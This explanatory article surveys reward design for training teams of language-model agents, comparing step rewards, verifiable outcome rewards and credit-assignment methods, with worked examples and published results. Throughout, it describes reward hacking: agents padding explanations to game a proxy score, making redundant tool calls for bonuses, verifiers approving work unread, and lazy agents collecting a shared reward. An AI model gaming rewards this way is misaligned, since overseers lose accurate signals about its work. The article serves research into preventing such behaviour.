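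Tool calls are easier to check than messages, since a program can tell whether a call ran without an error. But a successful call can still be useless. Suppose a team of research agents earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0.05 for each search that returns results. Twenty copies of the same search would earn as much as the answer. According to Zhang, agents rewarded for successful calls make many redundant ones, though Zhang doesn't say how often. Some training systems therefore make the tool reward depend on the final result.

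### When step rewards help

Step rewards remain attractive because they can show where an attempt went wrong. If a solver makes a mistake in the fourth of ten steps, an outcome reward of 0 penalises all ten. A good step score would credit the first three and penalise the fourth, so the solver could learn from partial progress even when it almost never reaches a correct answer.

The evidence for this advantage depends on how trainers use the scores. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys research on single models and finds that process reward models often work better than models that score only the whole solution for choosing the best of several existing answers. The advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards can do better and process reward models may suffer severe hacking. One likely reason is that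 choosing among a few answers gives the scorer few chances to err, whereas training keeps changing the model in whatever direction raises the score.

Step rewards can also catch a right answer that rests on wrong reasoning. This matters most when guessing is easy. A model is unlikely to guess that exactly 24 whole numbers divide 360, but it has an even chance of guessing whether more than 20 do. Wang and colleagues' task, choosing the better of two responses, is similarly easy to guess. When they tested existing models, the share of correct choices that came with flawed critiques was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for one smaller open model. On mathematics problems, correct answers with invalid reasoning were very rare.

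Wang and colleagues encountered hacks, but the process reward still improved their model. Its average score across seven benchmarks was 61.6% when trained without the reward and 63.4% when trained with it. (The paper prints 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.) MAPoRL's patched judge also helped. Three agents trained on text questions worked together on mathematics problems and raised their accuracy from 67.7% on the first turn to 72.0% on the third, while an untrained team's accuracy fell from 67.7% to 64.0%.

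Scoring the reasoning exactly tests the idea better, because it separates the effect of rewarding steps from the effect of scoring them badly. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used an exact score for a narrow task, in which a single language model with 4 billion parameters had to explain why an access-control system allowed or blocked a request. The system applied fixed rules to ten features, such as the tool, the target domain and the user's role, so a program could work through all 124,416 possible combinations and establish exactly which features determined the decision.

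The true score measured whether the model named the right features, and it deducted points for naming irrelevant ones or missing relevant ones. The researchers trained copies of the model with different rewards and tracked the true score throughout, starting from 0.731 for every copy.

| What the model was rewarded for | True score after 150 updates |
|---|---|
| The exact score for its reasons | 0.838 and 0.905 (two runs) |
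| Naming enough features to settle the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 (two runs) |
| Covering the relevant features, with no deduction for extra ones | 0.692 |
| Stating the right decision, whatever its reasons | 0.714 |

The second and third rewards encouraged padding, because a list of features that is enough to settle the decision is still enough when more are added. In the two runs with the second reward, the average number of features named rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6. One late explanation named eight features when three were enough. In the first of these runs, the proxy reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667.

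The outcome reward failed differently. The model almost always stated the right decision, so its rollouts nearly always received the same reward, and it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 updates. Its true score still drifted slightly down because the reward did not depend on the reasons. This mattered only because the designers cared about the reasons as well as the decision.

Padding seems to hurt performance, but how much is less certain. In the original runs, the model rewarded for naming enough features finished an average of 0.218 below the one trained on the exact score. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the comparison ten times with other software and settings. Padding lowered the result every time, but only by 0.017 to 0.096, and three of the ten differences were too small to distinguish clearly from chance.

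An imperfect step reward did not always lead to hacking in these experiments. In one run, a language-model judge replaced the exact program for identifying the features that an explanation named, and the true score reached 0.865. In two others, the reward came from an outdated set of rules with one rule missing, and the scores reached 0.875 and 0.840. Both kinds of reward were sometimes wrong, but they mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones. GRPO relies mainly on this ranking because it compares rollouts within a group. By contrast, the rewards that caused padding gave high scores to a bad habit that the model could easily learn.

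In practice, it is hard to find step scores that reliably rank a team's behaviour. A program can test whether a proof step is valid or a search returned results, but usually not whether the search was necessary or a message to a teammate was worth sending.

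## How does a verifiable outcome reward work for a team of agents?

A verifiable outcome reward avoids the difficulty of scoring steps and messages by scoring only the team's final output. A checker evaluates that output, and every agent learns from the result.

### One training step

Take the solver, verifier agent and corrector, and the question of how many whole numbers divide 360. A training step goes as follows:

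1. The team attempts the question several times. Each rollout runs from the solver's first line to the last rewrite.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each rollout, for instance by reading what the last agent wrote inside a box reserved for it. The rest of the conversation plays no part in the score.
3. The checker compares the answer with the stored 24 and returns 1 or 0.
4. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages by comparing them within the group.
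5. The training procedure applies each rollout's advantage to the text that each agent wrote in it. Search results and other text that an agent only read are left out of its update.

Here is one possible group of four rollouts:

| Rollout | Solver | Verifier agent | Corrector | Reward | Advantage for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | Reports no error | Not needed | 1 | +1 |
| B | 12 | Reports the missing factor 5 | 24 | 1 | +1 |
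| C | 12 | Reports no error | Not needed | 0 | −1 |
| D | 24 | Reports an error that isn't there | 18 | 0 | −1 |

The reward pushes the verifier agent in the right direction in all four cases. Its true report in B and its correct silence in A become more likely, while the missed error in C and the false alarm in D become less likely. But the solver's correct 24 earns +1 in A and −1 in D, and its wrong 12 earns +1 in B and −1 in C, so this group gives the solver no information about which answer was right. Over many groups, a correct first answer should lead to success more often, but this misdirected credit slows learning.

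Each agent's text updates that agent's own network, or a single network if the agents share one set of weights.

### What a checker establishes

How much a reward of 1 means depends on the checker.

| Checker | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | The final answer equals the reference | Whether the reasoning is valid and the reference is right |
| Unit tests | The program gives the expected output on the tested inputs | Other inputs, and qualities such as readability |
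| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the accepted axioms | Whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem |
| Game result | This team beat this opponent under these rules | How it would do against others, and whether the rules have a loophole |

A proof checker gives the strongest guarantee because it checks every step. Its results can also be used to train an agent that criticises other agents' work. Zhang cites CriticLean, a system that bases a critic's reward on whether the proof checker Lean accepts the formal result, rather than on another language model's judgement.

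Answer matching can give partial credit. In *WideSeek-R1*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an orchestrator and its sub-agents to fill in tables by searching for information. One question in their dataset asks for New Zealand's 13 national parks in a five-column table, or 65 cells. The main part of the reward is the F1 score over cells, which combines precision and recall. A team that returned ten perfect rows would score about 0.87. A team that returned all 13 correct rows and seven invented ones would score about 0.79, so padding the table lowers the reward.

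Partial credit matters here because a strict reward of 1 or 0 would have given almost every rollout the same score. Even after training, only 0.4% of the team's tables on the test benchmark were perfect.

The reference tables came from a language model too. Xu and colleagues had Gemini answer each question twice independently and discarded the question if the two answers matched on less than 90% of cells. This filter removes many ambiguous questions, but it can't catch a mistake that both answers share.

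Some answers are too loosely worded for a program to match. *VTool-R1* (2025), which trained single models to answer questions about charts and tables, used a small language model to decide whether an answer agreed with the reference. This task is narrower than judging a whole solution because the small model is given the correct answer, but it can still make mistakes that an exact match would not.

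### Passing one score to several agents

Xu and colleagues share the score in the simplest way. They compute one advantage per rollout and apply it to every token that the orchestrator and sub-agents wrote. They say they chose this method to avoid elaborate credit assignment, which could lead to reward hacking.

Summing the update over agents can still favour useless activity. Suppose two successful rollouts earn the same reward, but one uses two sub-agents and the other uses ten. Including the orchestrator, the first would count for three agents in the update and the second for eleven. Xu and colleagues therefore average over the agents in each rollout, and they report that this reduces a common failure in which the orchestrator keeps creating sub-agents without improving the answer.

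They also exclude from training any sub-agent that ran out of turns or memory in a rollout with a validly formatted answer. Otherwise, a sub-agent that never finished its work could receive a positive advantage because its teammates succeeded without it.

MAGRPO, the method that Liu, Chen and colleagues introduced for their writing and coding teams, works turn by turn. For each turn it adds up the team's rewards from that turn to the end, then subtracts the group's average:

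advantage at turn t = (rewards from turn t to the end) − (group mean of the same sum)

Every agent gets the same advantage for a given turn. If the only reward comes at the end, the sum is the same at every turn, so the whole rollout shares one advantage. MAGRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the four rollouts on the 360 problem would get +0.5 or −0.5 instead of +1 or −1.

Another approach gives the sub-agents only part of the orchestrator's result. Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, trained a main agent and a search agent with separate networks, using a method called M-GRPO. An output in an invalid format earned nothing. Otherwise, the rewards combined these parts:

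| Part of the reward | Weight for the main agent | Weight for the sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent's final answer is correct | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| A language model's rating of the subtask | None | 0.5 |
| Valid format | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The main agent's reward is almost entirely a verifiable outcome reward, but the sub-agent's is not. If ratings run from 0 to 1, a sub-agent with a perfect rating earns more when the team fails (0.6) than one with a rating of 0 earns when the team succeeds (0.5).

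Hong and colleagues call this balance crucial. If the final answer has too much weight, a sub-agent that did its job well is penalized for mistakes made elsewhere. A sub-agent can also learn to raise its rating in ways that don't help the team if the rating has too much weight. The paper's experiments vary which agents are trained and how the rollouts are aligned, but not the weights.

The number of calls to the sub-agent also varies between rollouts. M-GRPO randomly duplicates or drops sub-agent attempts until each rollout has eight, then compares them across the group. It compares each of the main agent's attempts only with its other attempts at the same question.

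When every agent produces a complete answer, as in a debate, a third option is to check each answer separately against the reference. *MARTI* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a software framework for training teams of agents, does this. If the correct answer is 24, an agent that answers 24 earns its reward even if a teammate answers 18. This doesn't work for a verifier agent that only writes a report, because there is no reference report to compare it with.

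### What the reward removes and what it leaves

Suppose the verifier agent writes long reports in half of its rollouts and short ones in the other half, and length has no effect on whether the team reaches 24. The team then succeeds equally often with either, so neither has a higher advantage on average. Chance may favour long reports in one group and short ones in the next, but the outcome reward doesn't consistently encourage padding, whereas a bonus of 0.1 for each plausible step would.

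The outcome reward also gives no credit for style, agreement or activity in themselves. A polite report earns no more than a blunt one, and three agents that agree on the wrong answer, 18, earn 0. A false alarm from the verifier agent earns nothing, and it loses reward whenever it misleads the corrector into a wrong answer. Any of these behaviors can still raise the reward if it improves the result, as when a longer report helps the corrector find a mistake.

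A team can become much more active when trained with an outcome reward. On the test questions, Xu and colleagues' team made about 84 searches per question after training, up from 23 before, and created about twice as many sub-agents. Its F1 score rose from 31.2% to 40.0%. The extra work probably helped, since the reward gave no credit for additional searches, but the experiment doesn't show how many of those searches were necessary.

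The reward covers only what the checker tests. In rollout A, a verifier agent that approved the solution without reading it would get the same +1 as one that checked every line. The agents also have no incentive to save computing time, to write messages that people can follow or to be accurate about anything that doesn't affect the answer. A weak checker may accept a wrong result, which gives the agents a new flaw to exploit.

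Trainers often add small rewards for things they want besides a correct answer. Xu and colleagues add 0.1 for a valid format and 0.05 for using a browsing tool at least once, and they subtract up to 0.1 for excessive length. The tool bonus is safer than one given for every call, because repeated calls don't increase the reward.

A bonus that is small compared with a full score can determine the whole GRPO update when the team is failing. Suppose all four tables in a group are validly formatted but contain no correct cells, and two of the four rollouts used the tool. The rewards are 0.15, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10. After normalisation, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as if two rollouts had solved the task and two had failed.

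### Where the choice came from

Developers came to prefer checkers when training single models. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 with two kinds of reward, described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Rules scored questions with definite answers, while a reward model scored free-form answers and creative writing. The report recommends rules wherever possible because they are "resistant to manipulation or exploitation".

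*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model on reasoning tasks by checking mathematical answers by rule and running programs against tests. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and to following the required format. DeepSeek used no neural reward models for these tasks, either for final answers or for individual steps, because it had seen such models become vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training. The paper explains this only briefly and gives no hacking rates.

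*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, finds that recent work favours rule-based outcome rewards because reward models are prone to hacking. It adds that rewarding correct formatting may be unnecessary, since a good prompt can teach the format, and may itself encourage hacking.

*VTool-R1* also supports rewarding only the final answer, which its developers went back to after trying penalties and rewards for tool use. The models stopped using tools when incorrect use was penalised, and rewarding successful calls led them to make calls that met the criteria but contributed nothing to the reasoning.

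Researchers also use verifiable outcome rewards to train teams of agents, though not uniformly. *MAS-Orchestra* (2026) gives its orchestrator a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, although some versions of its check can include subtask answers. Xu and colleagues say they chose a verifiable outcome reward to stabilise training and prevent reward hacking.

*Orchestra-o1* (2026) instead uses a judge to score each of the orchestrator's decisions, with the correct answer and an expert's decision as guidance. Its developers objected that a final-answer reward is sparse and takes a lot of computation, because the whole team has to run before the reward can be calculated. Scoring each decision avoids running the sub-agents repeatedly during training, but an orchestrator can earn a high score for a decision that only looks sensible.

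### What the trained teams achieved

The reward in MAGRPO's coding experiment is closer to a verifiable outcome reward than the one in its writing experiment, though it still mixes in other rewards. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models to write a Python program together. One wrote a helper function and the other wrote the main function. In the basic version, the models couldn't communicate.

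The reward had four levels, and the team had to satisfy each level before reaching the next. The first required both functions to be present, and the second required the code to be valid Python. The third gave more reward for each test the code passed. The fourth was a bonus for cooperation, available once at least one test had passed. The team earned a base bonus if the main function called the helper, and a larger one if the main function also did more than pass on the helper's output.

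The comparison used HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, and CoopHumanEval, a set the researchers assembled from problems that two agents can sensibly divide.

| Set-up | Test score, HumanEval | Test score, CoopHumanEval | Cooperation score, HumanEval | Cooperation score, CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 7-billion-parameter model, untrained | 64.8% | 63.4% | – | – |
| The same model, trained with GRPO | 65.6% | 66.7% | – | – |
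| Two 3-billion-parameter models, untrained | 42.5% | 40.1% | 22.7% | 24.0% |
| The same pair, trained for one turn | 61.6% | 71.2% | 83.4% | 83.7% |
| The same pair, trained for several turns with outside feedback | 68.4% | 75.0% | 84.9% | 86.3% |

Training helped the pair write working code, but on HumanEval its cooperation score rose by about 61 points and its test score by only 19. The pair still scored below the single model unless it received feedback between turns. The single model had no such feedback, so the last row isn't an even comparison.

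The cooperation score is also a loose measure of teamwork. In one solution, the helper could crash when comparing a number with text. The main function called the helper, caught any error and then solved the whole problem again itself. As Liu, Chen and colleagues point out, this makes the program more robust. But the program would qualify for the bonus as described even if the helper contributed nothing.

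Their writing results are harder to interpret. The trained pair scored 94.5% on summaries, compared with 23.2% for an untrained pair of the same kind and 36.7% for a larger single model. These percentages measure the same lengths, shared vocabulary and transition words that the training rewarded, so they don't establish that the summaries improved. The researchers list potential reward hacking as a limitation.

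MARTI tests correctness more cleanly because it uses mathematics problems with known answers. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, alone and in teams. They averaged accuracy over three benchmarks and compared the teams with a majority vote among four separate answers, which takes about as much compute.

| Method | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
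| One answer | 16.0% | 28.7% |
| Majority vote of four answers | 20.4% | 30.0% |
| Debate between two agents over two rounds | 19.5% | 32.1% |
| Three agents' answers combined by a fourth | 20.2% | 31.0% |

Before training, both teams did slightly worse than a simple vote. Afterwards they did slightly better, by 2.1 points in the case of debate. Most of the improvement came from training as such, since the lone model gained 12.7 points. (MARTI's most striking AIME result, which the paper gives as both 65.0 and 66.7, comes from a different model that the researchers adapted on the AIME questions themselves.)

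These teams did not learn from final correctness alone. MARTI adds a term that compares an agent's current answer with its own record:

reward = R + α × (R − Q)

R is the checker's score for the current answer, Q is the average of the agent's earlier scores in the conversation, and α sets the strength of the term. An agent that corrects a wrong answer earns 1 + α, while one that abandons a correct answer earns −α. All the scores come from the checker, so the term requires no separate judge. However, α must be modest. If the trainer adds up the rewards over two rounds, answering correctly twice earns 2 and going from wrong to right earns 1 + α, so with α above 1 the agent would earn more by starting with a wrong answer.

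With another small model, Qwen2.5-3B, removing the extra term lowered debate's average accuracy from 45.6% to 36.6%, slightly below the 37.6% of a single trained agent. Zhang and colleagues say that purely outcome-based rewards are more prone to instability and reward hacking over several turns. But they report only accuracy in this comparison, and the drop could equally come from a weaker learning signal.

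In a second comparison, from medicine, *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) trained a supervisor that consults specialised sub-agents, once with an outcome reward alone and once with an added process reward. Adding the process reward improved both the accuracy of the final classification and the supervisor's choice of which agents to call. The second improvement is unsurprising, because the process reward directly rewarded that choice.

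Both comparisons favour adding some intermediate reward, but accuracy doesn't measure how often a team earned reward for bad work. The most informative experiment would train the same team under each reward and count the hacks. Nobody seems to have done this yet, so the case for outcome rewards in teams rests mainly on reasoning about incentives and on experience with single models.

Zhang hypothesizes in a survey that methods with few intermediate rewards gain more, which is the opposite of what MARTI's result suggests. The survey's examples are Dr. MAS and Puppeteer, which use few such rewards, and MALT and SHARP, which use many. But a method can also show a large gain because its baseline was weak or its tasks were easy to improve on.

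## What is lost when only the final result is scored?

A team of agents may exchange hundreds of messages and then receive a single score for all of them. Padding and polite agreement can't raise that score by themselves, but the score provides little information for training. Often every rollout in a group gets the same score, so GRPO gets no learning signal from that group. When the scores do differ, they reveal little about any one step. When the team succeeds, a shared score also rewards agents that contributed nothing and steps that were mistakes.

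### Groups that teach nothing

When the reward is 1 or 0, GRPO gives every rollout in a group an advantage of zero if all of them fail or all succeed. For eight independent rollouts, each with probability p of success, the chance of this is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

| Success rate | Chance that a group of eight teaches nothing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 20% or 80% | 17% |
| 5% or 95% | 66% |
| 1% or 99% | 92% |

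Little is lost in an all-success group if the trainer wants only correct answers. More is lost if the trainer also cares about something else, as Arunkumar and colleagues did when their model kept stating the right decision for poor reasons. In an all-failure group, a near miss scores 0, the same as a page of nonsense. All-failure groups are the bigger problem because they are most common on the hardest tasks, where the team has most to learn.

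Working in a team can make success rarer. Suppose three agents each do their part correctly 30% of the time, independently, and the team succeeds only if all three do. The team then succeeds 2.7% of the time, and about 80% of groups of eight attempts contain no success, compared with about 6% for a single agent with a 30% success rate. Teammates that can repair each other's mistakes improve these odds, but an agent that has mastered its own part still gets no reward while the others keep failing.

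Larger groups are more likely to contain at least one success, but they take more compute. Zhang points out that collecting a group of eight rollouts takes eight times as much compute as collecting one, and a single rollout may already involve dozens of sub-agents.

### One score for hundreds of steps

Moonshot reports that Kimi K2.5 can coordinate up to 1,500 steps on one task. According to Zhang, spreading one final reward over that many decisions leaves a weak and noisy signal for each.

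A rough calculation shows how weak a signal the final result gives about any single choice made along the way. Suppose a team succeeds about half the time, and we want to know which of two ways of phrasing a search works better. With n rollouts for each phrasing, the standard error of the difference in success rates is √(0.5/n), so detecting a true difference d at two standard errors takes an n of about 2/d². If the better phrasing adds 20 percentage points, 50 rollouts of each are enough. If it adds one point, we need 20,000 of each. GRPO doesn't run a test like this, and it reinforces a habit many times if the habit helps on many tasks, but small effects still take many rollouts to distinguish from noise.

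Some steps also matter far more than others. Zhang gives the example of a critic's message that a plan won't work, which could turn a 1,500-step failure into a success. A uniform score gives that message the same credit as routine messages. Most academic methods in Zhang's survey were trained on rollouts of roughly 10 to 100 steps, so their results may overstate how well credit assignment works at the lengths companies report.

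### When a mistake earns the team's reward

A verifier agent that wrongly rejects the solver's correct answer of 24 still earns the team's reward if the corrector also answers 24. If half the rollouts in the group fail, GRPO gives the wrong rejection an advantage of +1, so this update makes wrong rejections more likely.

Over many groups, the shared score does discourage false alarms, but only weakly. If the corrector still gets the right answer after nine in ten false alarms, the verifier agent earns 0.9 on average for raising one and 1 for staying silent about a correct solution. It has to learn from that difference of 0.1 despite the variation in score that its teammates cause. If the corrector learns to ignore every report, the difference disappears.

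In MarsRL, Liu, Du and colleagues avoid this by scoring each role against the reference answer. The solver and the corrector each earn a positive reward if their own solution matches the reference and a negative one if it doesn't. The verifier agent earns a positive reward for accepting a correct solution or reporting an error in an incorrect one, and a negative reward for the wrong verdict. In the example, the solver and corrector would earn positive rewards and the verifier agent a negative one.

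MarsRL also changes what GRPO compares. The solver writes eight solutions to a problem. Each later agent takes two outputs from the agent before it and writes a group of responses to each. GRPO therefore compares verdicts on the same solution, rather than a verdict on an easy solution with a verdict on a hard one.

The gains on AIME 2025 also appeared on BeyondAIME, a harder set of problems. The researchers trained two further versions in which only some of the roles supplied training data:

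| Roles that supplied training data | Solver alone, BeyondAIME | Full team, BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 63.3% |
| Solver | 67.3% | 66.0% |
| Verifier agent and corrector | 69.0% | 71.1% |
| All three | 70.2% | 73.8% |

Training the model only to check and correct solutions improved its solving more than training it to solve did. Liu, Du and colleagues think it learned to reason at greater length. Its reports and corrections grew from about 5,000 tokens to 30,000, and its solutions grew from 19,000 to 28,000 even though it was never trained to write them. The trained verifier and corrector also helped other models. With DeepSeek V3.1 as the solver, they raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 86.2% to 91.2%.

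These runs show that training with separate rewards works. None of them used a shared reward, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from separating the rewards.

The verifier agent's reward also depends on its verdict, not its explanation. If the solver answers 12 because it forgot the factor 5, a report that wrongly attributes the error to the powers of 2 gets the same reward as one that finds the real mistake. The method also works only if each role's output includes something a program can compare with the reference, and a planner's plan or a researcher's notes may not.

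### Agents that stop contributing

A shared reward can also go to an agent that does almost nothing. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies such lazy agents in ReMA, an earlier system in which two agents take turns. A meta-thinking agent plans and monitors the work, and a reasoning agent with the same weights carries out the steps. ReMA computes one advantage from the final answer and applies it to every turn.

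In one example, the agents had to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The word has seven letters, including two Es and two Ls, so the answer is 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260. The meta-thinking agent was supposed to plan, but it did the calculation itself, overlooked the second E, and got 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoning agent left its turn blank. The meta-thinking agent then declared the problem finished, and the reasoning agent submitted 2,520.

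The researchers measured laziness by blocking the model's attention to one turn and recording how much its predictions for the next turn changed. They used the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A small change means the turn had little influence. In the untrained team, both agents had substantial influence. After ReMA training, the reasoning agent had much less influence than the meta-thinking agent, and over a longer run its influence fell almost to zero.

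This measures influence, not usefulness. A confident mistake that sends a teammate in the wrong direction would score highly.

The researchers trace part of the problem to the update rule. ReMA averages over the turns in a rollout, so each turn in a rollout of T turns has a weight of 1/T. Suppose two rollouts start the same way and both reach the right answer, one after 2 turns and the other after 6. Each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the first rollout and 1/6 in the second. If the turns are otherwise equal, the choice that led to the short rollout gets three times the reinforcement.

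Their theorem states this in general. Let Z be the size of a turn's contribution to the update before the division by T. The short rollout gets the larger push whenever

Z(long) / Z(short) < T(long) / T(short)

In the example, the long rollout's contribution would have to be more than three times as large to outweigh the short one's. The researchers also found that rollouts with blank or copied turns were shorter than others during the first 20 training steps. The averaging would therefore favour lazy rollouts whenever they succeed.

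It should do the opposite when both rollouts fail. Zhang, Li and colleagues write that the short rollout is penalised less when both have negative advantages, but their formula implies that it is penalised three times as much per turn. The theorem therefore explains laziness best on problems that one agent can usually solve alone.

On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, a team of agents built on a 7-billion-parameter model scored 75.0% before ReMA training and 74.4% after it, a difference of three problems. The team's average over seven benchmarks rose from 50.2% to 52.0%, but a single agent trained with GRPO averaged 55.1%. Telling the agents not to give trivial responses raised the ReMA team's MATH500 score to 75.6%.

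The researchers' own method, Dr. MAMR, makes three changes:

- It stops dividing by the number of turns.
- It rewards turns that influence the next one. To make the estimate steadier, it averages the influence of turns that express nearly the same idea in different rollouts.
- It lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. A restart earns a reward if hiding that work makes a correct final answer more probable or an incorrect one less probable.

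(As printed, the formula for influence has its sign reversed and would favour turns that matter less. This is presumably a slip.)

With these changes, the team scored 78.4% on MATH500 in one of the paper's comparisons and 78.6% in another. It averaged 58.4% over the seven benchmarks, so it now outperformed the single agent. On the four benchmarks that the researchers used to test each change, the full method averaged 50.0%. Restoring the division by turns lowered this to 45.0%. The update rule was evidently only part of the problem, because the average also fell to 43.6% without the influence reward and to 47.2% without restarts.

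Laziness is only partly reward hacking. When a lazy agent's team gives the right answer, the agent gets a high reward without contributing, but the reward is still accurate if it was meant only to measure correct answers. In the ELLIPSE case, the answer was wrong and there was no reward to exploit. The preference for short rollouts comes from the update rule and would persist with a perfect checker. Laziness becomes a hack when the designers also want each agent to do its part, for example when a verifier agent is supposed to check solutions but approves them without reading them.

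The influence reward is easier to hack. The model's own probabilities determine this intermediate reward, so an agent could earn it by writing something striking but useless. Zhang, Li and colleagues weighted it at a tenth of the outcome signal and report no such problem. In a separate run, they scored each turn with a process reward model, and training collapsed after about 30 steps. They blame reward hacking, but the cause may have been more technical, because they added the score to the ratio that tracks how far the policy has moved, and that ratio also controls clipping.

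### Asking what would have happened otherwise

A more direct way to assign credit is to ask how the team would have done if one agent had acted differently. Difference rewards, an older method, replace an agent's action with a default action and subtract the resulting reward from the actual one. This requires another simulation for each agent, and the right default is often unclear.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, addressed both difficulties with COMA. They trained a central critic, a network that sees the whole situation and estimates the team's future reward, Q, for any combination of actions. The critic is needed only during training. An agent's advantage compares the action it took with the average over all the actions it might have taken, while its teammates' actions stay the same:

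advantage = Q(action taken) − Σ (probability of each possible action × Q for that action)

Suppose the solver has made a mistake, and the critic estimates a 90% chance of success if the verifier agent reports it and 30% if it stays silent. If the agent currently reports half the time, the average estimate is 60%, so reporting gets +0.3 and silence gets −0.3.

COMA was designed for small sets of actions, such as the moves of a unit in the game StarCraft. A language model's action may be a whole message, and there are too many possible messages to list. Recent methods for language models therefore either remove an agent's contribution or sample a few alternatives to it.

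*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduced SHARP, which removes contributions. Its starting point is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages how much a member adds to every possible combination of the others. Calculating this for a team of language models would take too many runs, so SHARP masks one sub-agent's work at a time:

credit = reward with the sub-agent − reward with the sub-agent masked

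If the team is right with a sub-agent and wrong without it, the sub-agent's credit is 1. If the sub-agent makes no difference, its credit is 0, and if it turns a right answer into a wrong one, its credit is −1. The planner that assigns the work receives a share of its sub-agents' positive credit. SHARP weights the team's result and an agent's own credit at 0.9 each and adds up to 0.1 for valid tool calls. Leaving tool calls aside, a sub-agent whose work made a successful team's answer right receives 1.8, while one that made no difference receives only the 0.9 for the team's result.

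The shortcut of masking one sub-agent at a time can miss contributions that the Shapley value would count. Suppose two sub-agents find the same essential fact. The team still succeeds if only one of them is masked, so both get a credit of 0. Their Shapley values would be 1/2 each.

Masking also creates an unnatural situation. In one of SHARP's published examples, a sub-agent found a historical population share of 92%. When its work was masked, the planner wrote that the tool's response was missing and guessed 85%. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that removing an agent changes what its teammates read, and that more rollouts can't correct the resulting bias. The bias can distort comparisons between agents, but it doesn't affect the ranking of different messages at the same point.

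Chen and colleagues' own method, C3, replaces a message with another that the same agent might have written. It keeps everything before that point, runs the rest of the team's work to the end several times, and compares the average reward with that of the other alternatives. Suppose a planner writes two plans and an executor writes four solutions for each:

| Plan | Correct solutions | Advantage for the plan | Advantage for a correct solution | Advantage for a wrong solution |
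|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 of 4 | +0.50 | +0.33 | −1.00 |
| Second | 1 of 4 | −0.50 | +1.00 | −0.33 |

The only correct solution to the second plan gets the highest advantage, while the plan loses credit. A shared score would have reinforced both. C3 could similarly compare a false error report on a correct solution with no report on the same solution.

*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to Dr. MAMR, solves a narrower problem and doesn't estimate each agent's contribution. Agents may work on different subsets of rollouts. A corrector, for example, might see only the hard cases, so comparing its results with the whole group's average would be unfair. Dr. MAS instead uses the mean and standard deviation of rewards from the rollouts in which that agent participated, counting a rollout once for each turn the agent took in it.

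Suppose the corrector is needed in four of ten rollouts and succeeds in one of those four, while the other six rollouts all succeed. The group's mean is 0.7 and the corrector's own mean is 0.25.

| Corrector's result | Advantage from the group's statistics | Advantage from its own statistics |
|---|---|---|
| One success | +0.65 | +1.73 |
| Each of three failures | −1.53 | −0.58 |

With the group's statistics, the corrector's average advantage is about −0.98, mainly because it gets the hard cases. With its own, the average is zero, and its one successful repair stands out. Feng and colleagues prove that a mismatch like this can also make updates too large. Apart from a correction term that they expect to be small, the average squared size of an agent's update grows by the factor

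(agent's variance + (agent's mean − group mean)²) / group variance

In this case, the value is (0.1875 + 0.2025) / 0.21, or about 1.86. Using the agent's own statistics brings it back to 1. But a bystander that takes part in every rollout still gets the same advantage as its teammates.

### What finer credit costs and gains

| Method | Extra cost | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| COMA | A central critic during training, but no extra simulations | Significantly better average performance in StarCraft than other multi-agent methods with critics |
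| SHARP | An extra evaluation for each sub-agent, raising the time per batch from about 684 to 1,345 seconds | 50.76 instead of 47.00 on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions |
| C3 | Several continuations for each message it evaluates | 82.8% on MATH500, compared with 74.5% for MAGRPO |
| Dr. MAS | A separate mean and standard deviation for each agent, from existing rollouts | 5.6% on mathematics and 15.2% on search over ordinary GRPO, averaged over 16 attempts |

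These gains were measured on different models and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Dr. MAS is the easiest to recommend because it adds almost no overhead, and Feng and colleagues report that it also removed most of the spikes in update size.

SHARP's gain was smaller elsewhere. Its average over four benchmarks was 32.56, compared with 30.81 for the best competing team. After training, 4.40% of sub-agent calls harmed the result, down from 5.48%, and 12.96% helped, up from 11.03%. More than four calls in five still made no measurable difference, although some may have duplicated useful work.

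The "harmful" label depends on the checker as well. In one published case, a team of agents was asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The sub-agent reported that formal parties did not yet exist, and the team answered accordingly. With the sub-agent masked, the team answered "Democratic-Republican", a party that formed later. SHARP classed the sub-agent as harmful, although it was right about the history. When the checker is wrong, assigning credit to each agent can penalize the one that was correct.

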